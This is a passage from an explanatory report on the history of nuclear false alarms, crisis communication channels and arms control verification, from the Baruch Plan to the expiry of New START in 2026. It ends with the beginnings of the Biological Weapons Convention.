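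The officers had three reasons to distrust the numbers. The satellites and radars, some of which reported directly to the command posts, had detected nothing. The missiles did not appear in any order that made sense for an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

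Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to war. They pointed out that starting the bombers' engines protected the planes from a surprise attack without launching them. But in 1985 GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that repairs and management changes had cost more than $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

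### Petrov and Able Archer, 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when the computers reported five missiles coming from the United States. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations were very bad. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the error.

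Petrov could not launch missiles himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and their radars would have found nothing a few minutes later. He may have prevented a war, or only about fifteen minutes of alarm among Soviet leaders. Nobody knows how they would have reacted, but they were old, suspicious and afraid of a surprise attack, so his decision could well have mattered.

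In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised requesting and authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and the exercise included some of them. The National Security Archive lists new procedures for releasing weapons and slips of the tongue in which staff called bomber flights "strikes". According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, armed Soviet fighters went on alert in East Germany, and flights stopped for at least a week. General Leonard Perroots, who led American air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the alert level in response, without knowing at the time how worried the Soviets might be.

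How dangerous the exercise was is still disputed. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that it might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (National Security Archive, 2015) published this finding. Warnings from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, support it. So do Soviet documents released by the National Security Archive (2018), although they show that officials feared a first strike only "to varying degrees".

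But an American intelligence estimate in 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argues that the war scare is largely a myth, because Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and the top leadership did not treat it as an emergency. The military alerts are well documented, but they could have been precautions against a danger few people thought likely. One can reasonably conclude that the exercise raised the risk of war, but it is much harder to show that war was close.

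### A rocket from Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps the first in an attack meant to blind Russia's defences. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch beforehand, but the message never reached the radar crews (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023). President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes deciding whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Meanwhile, radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

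Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this incident perhaps one of the closest calls so far. Sceptics reply that Russia was on good terms with the West, that one missile would have been an odd way to begin a war, and that Yeltsin talked publicly about the briefcase the next day. The alert did go to the Russian president for a decision, which never happened with NORAD's alerts in 1979 or 1980, but Yeltsin's advisers had strong reasons to wait.

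### Judgment, redundancy and luck

Individual judgment best explains Petrov's report, because his information was incomplete and he had to weigh it himself. Redundancy, or having several independent ways to check a warning, best explains June 1980. A careless officer might have made things worse that night, but the sensor data gave even an average one good reason to wait. Arkhipov used good judgment on B-59, but it was luck that he was travelling on that submarine rather than one of the brigade's other three, and that the stairway was blocked.

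The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that redundancy is as reliable as it looks. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents are almost bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and whose failures spread before anyone can step in. Safety devices make such systems more complex, and the line test that caused the 1980 alarm was a safety measure.

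The benefit of a second check also depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or 98 a year. Suppose satellites and radars each wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm one alarm in 10,000, or roughly one a century. But if one alarm in 1,000 has a source that causes errors in both, such as software they share, both will wrongly confirm an alarm about once every nine years.

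Sagan also argues that military organisations learn poorly from accidents, because admitting a flaw in the system embarrasses the people who run it. He found that during the Cuban crisis a training tape at a New Jersey radar station produced a false report of a missile heading for Florida. In 1979, seventeen years later, the same kind of mistake caused a false alarm at NORAD. Brown told Carter that such an incident could not recur, but seven months later a faulty chip caused another false alarm. Brown then told Carter to expect another, but insisted that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action.

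Scholars of high-reliability organisations, such as Todd La Porte, are more optimistic. They found that some dangerous operations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, achieve very good safety records through training, redundancy and a willingness to report errors. On this view, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 count in the system's favour because people caught every one of them. NORAD also learned something. It launched no fighters in June 1980, and afterwards it changed the line test so that it no longer looked like an attack. But nobody in Washington expected a war when these alarms occurred. Sagan's more serious worry is that officers would have read the same numbers differently in a crisis, or if the Soviets had tested a missile at the same time.

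In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the chip failed, Odom urged an outside inquiry because the military could not be left to investigate itself. He compared the American war plan to those of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that a president would not have to act on a doubtful warning and could respond at a time of his choosing rather than in the "five or ten minutes" that NORAD's warning allowed.

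The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas puts more weight on luck, by which he means that nuclear weapons stayed unused for reasons outside anyone's control, or even because control had failed. Kennedy could not have managed the danger on B-59 because he did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Pelopidas argues that historians and officials tend to credit deterrence or good crisis management for such outcomes, and that this leaves governments overconfident about the next crisis. Some participants in the Cuban crisis also credited luck. Kennedy's adviser Dean Acheson attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

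The main reply is that claims about luck are easy to make but hard to test, because a lucky accident matters only if nothing else would have prevented war. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both badly frightened and looking for a way out, and a single nuclear explosion at sea would probably have made them look harder. The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that leaders wanted so much to avoid another world war that the famous close calls were not very close. This reply is a fair answer to the claim that only luck saved the world, but it does not answer Pelopidas's narrower point that the leaders' caution had no effect on what happened on B-59.

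### How little survival proves

The absence of nuclear war tells us surprisingly little about how large the risk was. If the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 45 years without one, about the length of the Cold War, is 0.99 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 64 per cent. At 3 per cent a year it is about 25 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should end the 45 years about 71 per cent confident in the lower one. That is a modest change for such a long wait. (A risk of 10 per cent a year is much less plausible, because the world would then have had less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.)

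Survival is equally weak evidence of whether the safeguards worked. Measures that cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 2 per cent to 1 would raise the chance of passing 45 years safely from 40 per cent to 64, but we can't infer from a single peaceful outcome which risk we faced.

We can learn more from near-misses, but only if we know how close each one came to war. If each of the six episodes described here had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so is about 6 per cent. If the chance in each was 1 in 10, the total rises to 47 per cent. We cannot tell from the documents which figure is nearer the truth, because they seldom show what people further up the chain of command would have done.

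### Hotlines, locks and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev broadcast his final reply on the radio to save time. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet Union had earlier proposed better communications, but only as part of a larger disarmament programme. After the crisis, both governments were willing to agree on communications separately. Miller (2020) records that the United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed the agreement on 20 June, about six weeks before the treaty banning most nuclear tests.

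The hotline was a teleprinter line, so that each leader could read an exact text and think before replying. The best evidence that it helped comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. The message removed a plausible cause of misunderstanding, though nobody can show that Moscow would otherwise have reacted dangerously.

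Each country could fit coded locks to its own nuclear weapons without an agreement. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, and American officials later discussed them openly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit them too. The locks prevent a rogue officer or a thief from using a weapon, but they don't stop a president from releasing the code because of a false alarm. American missile submarines had no such locks until the 1990s.

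The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) committed the United States and the Soviet Union to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons. They also had to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents, worrying signals on their warning systems, and planned missile launches towards the other's territory. A secret protocol of 1976 updated the arrangements for urgent messages on the hotline. These measures worked poorly in 1979. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", apparently after reading about it in the press. The US government took nearly three weeks to reply, and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

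The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement has a better record. American and Soviet warships had been following, buzzing and sometimes hitting each other for years. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, avoid simulating attacks and use common signals, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. American officials reported that dangerous encounters became much less frequent. This decline is some of the best evidence for any of these measures, because the encounters were common enough to count. It could partly reflect better relations in the 1970s, though the annual meetings continued through the early 1980s, when relations were much worse. The rules could not stop deliberate collisions, such as when Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

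In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which exchange messages around the clock. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. In a good example from Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the United States put its forces on higher alert on 11 September 2001 and told Moscow through the centres that this was "not directed at Russia". They argue that the Norwegian rocket would have caused no alarm if Norway had sent its notice to the Russian centre, which was in the defence ministry. That is plausible, but it assumes the centre would have passed the message on correctly. Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, favours such arrangements, but she and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented escalation.

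### The channels in 2026

The centres kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. In 2023, after Russia suspended its part in the treaty, staff at both centres were still testing the line several times a day. Both governments also said they would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

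New START expired on 5 February 2026. TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) quotes a Russian analyst who urged Russia and the United States to keep exchanging launch notices. The 1988 agreement requiring these notices does not depend on New START, so the duty did not lapse, but the analyst's appeal does not show that the exchange continued. The evidence is firmer for an emergency line between the two militaries. The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports that they kept it open throughout the war in Ukraine and agreed in February to resume regular high-level talks.

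The wider dialogue has been less reliable. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying that Russia and the United States were not discussing arms control. The same month, the United States and 40 other countries called on all governments to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Moscow dismissed the appeal as unfounded, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear forces. Their leaders then met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National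 Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), from another state outlet.

China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* proposes extending the two existing agreements to Britain, France and China, so that the five oldest nuclear powers would all warn each other. This would cost very little and require no one to give up a weapon. It would help most in a case like the Norwegian rocket, where a government has nothing to hide and only needs to get a message to the right officials.

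## Nuclear test bans, non-proliferation and arms reduction

Limiting nuclear weapons is harder than setting up hotlines and launch notices because it takes mutual restraint, and each government wants verification, a way to check that the others are complying. The first attempt was also the most ambitious. In 1946 the United States, which had about nine atomic bombs when no other country had any, proposed handing control of the whole technology to an international body.

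### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical adviser. Their report of March 1946 described an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and license harmless ones. This would have made violations easier to identify, since any uranium mine the Authority didn't own would break the rules, whatever its purpose. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report deliberately left out punishments to avoid suggesting that Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union.

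Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his version, the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system of control was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and then discuss how to check that everyone had obeyed. He also refused to give up the veto.

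Either order of inspection and disarmament would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its mines, factories and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. If the United States had then refused to give them up, it would have known which Soviet sites to bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own, at a time when American troops were leaving Europe and Soviet troops were not. Smaller steps would have helped only a little, because the first inspections reveal the most and the last few bombs matter the most.

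A better sequence of steps probably would not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told Stalin that Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. In November Stalin agreed to offer permanent inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Washington was not flexible either. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes Oppenheimer's complaint that the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.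 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

The first nuclear arms agreement that worked banned tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the explosion, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

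Fallout from later tests reached everyone. It contained strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. Volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth, and in 1961 scientists reported that the strontium-90 in the teeth had risen as testing increased. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered more than 9,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against testing.

This pressure helps explain why governments wanted to stop testing, but not which tests they agreed to ban. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally paused testing while they negotiated a complete ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb in history. Meanwhile, the talks were stuck on underground tests.

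Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere because its debris drifts across borders. American aircraft carrying filters had detected the first Soviet test this way. An underground test produces little except a tremor, and seismographs in the early 1960s could not reliably tell a small test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site to be certain. The United States gradually lowered its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

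The difference between three and seven inspections mattered more than it looks. If instruments leave 70 tremors a year unexplained and ten of them are secret tests, three random inspections have a 37 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 68 per cent chance. A government might risk testing secretly under three inspections but hesitate under seven.

In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and finished it in ten days. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provides for no inspections, because each party could rely on its own instruments to detect violations. To win over the American military, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing.

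The treaty reduced fallout. Radioactive carbon in the air of the northern hemisphere peaked at nearly twice its natural level at about the time of the treaty, then fell for decades. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the air until 1974 and 1980, but the three original parties had done nearly all the earlier atmospheric testing. The treaty did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but almost all the later ones were underground. This shift is reasonable evidence that the treaty changed behaviour, since a government that wanted so many tests would otherwise have done some of them in the air, where testing was simpler.

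Seismographs have improved enough since then to make a complete ban much easier to check. Governments agreed on one in 1996, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but it cannot take effect until the United States, China and several other countries ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume, though his energy secretary said this did not mean nuclear explosions.

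### The bargain of 1968

In March 1963 Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China tested a bomb the following year. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the test surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on a treaty.

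The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, provided they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and do not help others to get one. Every other member promises never to acquire a nuclear weapon and accepts inspection. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours will not acquire the bomb either. Two rivals that each want the bomb only if the other has it face a coordination problem, which signing the treaty helps to solve.

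The superpowers had refused the Baruch Plan, but they could accept this because it did not require either of them to disarm first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a further explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues: by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither was trying to lock in a monopoly, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb.

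The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation founded in 1957 that some people now want to copy for AI. A country tells the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find 510, the missing 10 kilograms is more than the 8 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb (the figure for weapons-grade uranium is 25). This method is less reliable at very large plants. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, and measures it to within 1 per cent, could lose 80 kilograms without the records showing it.

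Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what countries had declared. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been working on a bomb in secret and might have been less than a year from testing one. The agency's board then told inspectors to look for undeclared material too. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can choose to accept, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The system still has gaps. The agency largely missed a reactor Syria was building until Israel bombed it in 2007.

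*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish countries itself. Its board can only refer them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Iran was referred and sanctioned after an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002. It accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer account for some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

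Countries that sell nuclear equipment have added their own controls. After India used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Rosenthal and Stern, in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, point out that without common rules, buyers will look for the seller with the weakest conditions. A single supplier can therefore undermine the controls, as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did when he sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

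Alliances give countries less reason to build nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, has promised to defend Japan and its NATO allies. Such promises also give the United States leverage, which it used in the 1970s to press South Korea to abandon a weapons programme. Promises made outside an alliance are less reliable. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it could not have fired without Moscow's codes. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

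### Why there are nine nuclear states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline for judging this apparent success, because he was describing a possibility and his earlier forecasts were already failing. According to Rosenthal and Stern, he said in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only China joined the four existing nuclear powers in that time, even though there was no NPT yet to hold the others back.

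Comparing members with non-members is not enough to show whether the treaty works, because countries chose whether to join. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb, while the other 20 want it and half of those are likely to try to get it. If the 80 joined the treaty and the 20 stayed out, no members would try and about half of the non-members would, so the treaty would look extremely effective even if it had changed nothing.

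Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in 2016. Each of their observations was one country in one year. They used a country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. If the matching works, the countries in each pair had about the same reasons to want a bomb, and the main remaining difference is membership. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports their estimates of the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons as 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. These are a model's predictions for countries with given characteristics, so the ratio of almost six to one is more informative than either figure.

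Researchers can match only on what they can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to hide that aim. CSIS notes that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some programmes began. Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

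Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all joined the treaty and then cheated, which weakens the objection that it only attracted countries that did not want the bomb. No country has built a weapon while under the treaty's inspections, and North Korea left before it tested one. But most of these cases also involved sanctions, threats or bombing, and New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* suggests that other influences may have done more than the treaty. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, mainly by making secret programmes riskier and giving other governments grounds to act. The evidence cannot show how many countries it stopped.

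### Counting another country's missiles

While the NPT was taking effect, the superpowers were still adding to their arsenals. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed that each let the other photograph its military sites from the air, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. From 1960, satellites took such photographs without permission. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile forces with SALT I, a similar agreement reached in 1972. They argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites had become good enough at counting missile silos. The agreement required no inspectors, but each side had to promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

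The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on trucks, which could move at night and were hard for satellites to track. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but its officials later decided they could not accept them because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories.

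Under the treaty, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and in 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites to check the lists. Inspectors from each side then watched the other burn, crush or blow up its missiles, 2,692 in all by the middle of 1991. For another ten years, they could visit former missile sites at short notice.

Each side also kept inspectors at the gate of one factory in the other's country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled a banned missile's, so the Americans installed a scanner that could tell the two apart without revealing the technical details of the permitted missile.

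START I, signed in 1991, reduced long-range weapons. It had to count warheads, which satellites cannot see because they sit inside the nose of a missile. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, however many it actually carried, so that a limit on missiles also limited warheads. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number.

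New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year the two governments exchanged full lists, in which every missile and bomber had its own identification number. They also notified each other when one moved. Satellites helped them check the lists.

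Russia and the United States also checked each other's declarations in up to 18 inspections a year. On a typical visit to a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and technicians opened it but kept the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them but not study them. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

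Inspecting one missile per visit is enough to make cheating risky. Suppose a base has 50 missiles and its owner has put extra warheads on five. One inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten inspections have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Bombers were an exception under New START. Each counted as one warhead, although some can carry 16 or more. Bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors would have had nothing to count. The official totals therefore understated what the two air forces could deliver. The treaty also dropped START I's permanent monitoring at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because of the cost and because the two countries trusted each other more by then.

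### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, including retired ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that 12,241 remained in January 2025, a fall of 83 per cent. Russia had about 5,460 of these and the United States about 5,180. China had 600, France 290, Britain 225, India 180, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50. Some published totals are lower, usually because they leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

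The treaties deserve only part of the credit for the reductions. INF and START removed missiles, launchers and bombers, but did not require anyone to destroy a warhead. The American stockpile had been shrinking since 1967, well before either treaty. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev separately announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, thousands on each side. They did this without a treaty or inspections, as the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was running out of money.

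The United States and Russia would probably have made large cuts in the 1990s even without START, but each would have known less about what the other was keeping. Verification made it safer to cut and made it harder for either country to reverse its cuts without the other noticing.

### Openness as a danger

Coe and Vaynman think treaties like these are the exception. Countries spent 2.2 per cent of world output on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals could both save money if they agreed to stay equally matched at a lower level. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals usually don't because inspectors who can find hidden weapons will also learn other things, such as where to attack. They don't think fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is enough, because a country can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side look.

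Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Suppose secret arming costs 1 and has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and that success would be worth 100 more than getting caught. Cheating is then worth 9 on average. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to the country, which it loses if the cheating comes to light. To deter cheating, the chance of exposure must be at least 9 in 20, or 45 per cent. One time in ten the effort works and the new weapons reveal themselves. Monitors therefore have to catch about 39 per cent of the remaining attempts. If success were worth 190 instead of 100, they would have to catch 89 per cent. (This leaves out the discount that the full model applies to future gains.)

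Openness also has an upper limit. Each extra site that inspectors visit improves the monitoring country's prospects in a war, until it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that point comes when inspections catch half of all attempts, a deal is possible in the first case at any detection rate between 39 and 50 per cent, but in the second case no level of inspection satisfies both governments. Where satellites and spies can already see enough, the problem does not arise, because the inspected country gives nothing extra away.

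The history fits this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam.

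Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion goes too far because it holds only if Washington wanted just to disarm Saddam, and by their own account it was also working to remove him.

The INF Treaty raises another difficulty for the theory. New inspection rules made openness less risky, but much of the change on the Soviet side came when Gorbachev's government decided that its generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment rather than protecting important secrets. If a risk can go from severe to mild because a new leader sees it differently, politics explains more than the model allows. Governments can also want a treaty for reasons other than saving money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have often served disarmament, stability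 and national advantage at once, with different officials supporting the same text for different reasons. Coe and Vaynman answer that even people who want superiority should prefer to get it cheaply.

The theory is better at explaining why agreements fail to begin than why they end. The United States left the Iran agreement while inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance, and Russia stopped New START inspections during its war in Ukraine, after both sides had accepted them for a decade.

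Better technology will not necessarily help. As *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, information that a government can use to check an agreement may also help it gain a military advantage. A neutral inspector that reported only whether a country had complied would avoid this if both sides trusted it, but the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gave other governments a reason not to. The INF scanner and the New START covers seem more promising, because they limited what an inspector could learn even if the inspector was a spy.

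### After New START

When the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START became the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. The United States had withdrawn from the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Russia refused New START inspections from August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, though both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

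When the treaty expired in February 2026, no formal agreement replaced or extended it. Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. Both have spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for them, so either could deploy more warheads without building anything new, and the other would find it hard to tell how many had been added.

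China makes a new treaty harder to design. SIPRI estimated that China was adding about 100 warheads a year, and China has refused to join talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Some American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China together. If the United States insisted on matching their combined total, and Russia insisted on matching the United States, both demands could be met only if China had no warheads.

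The NPT still obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Members review the treaty at a conference about every five years. The 2015 conference ended without an agreed statement because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. The next conference was due to open in New York on 27 April 2026, less than three months after New START expired. Members extended the NPT itself indefinitely in 1995, and many of those without nuclear weapons agreed in the belief that the arsenals would keep shrinking.

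## The conventions on biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties each ban a whole class of weapon for everyone, whereas nuclear treaties mostly limit weapons that some governments intend to keep. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 prohibits weapons made from germs and toxins but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both built on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using such weapons in war but let governments make and store them. Members have violated both conventions. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the BWC, and Syria killed civilians with gas after joining the CWC.

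### Nixon's decision, 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years when President Richard Nixon took office. The subject had become embarrassing because thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and critics at home and abroad objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a memo in which Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review.

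On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defences such as vaccines. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. He also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then.

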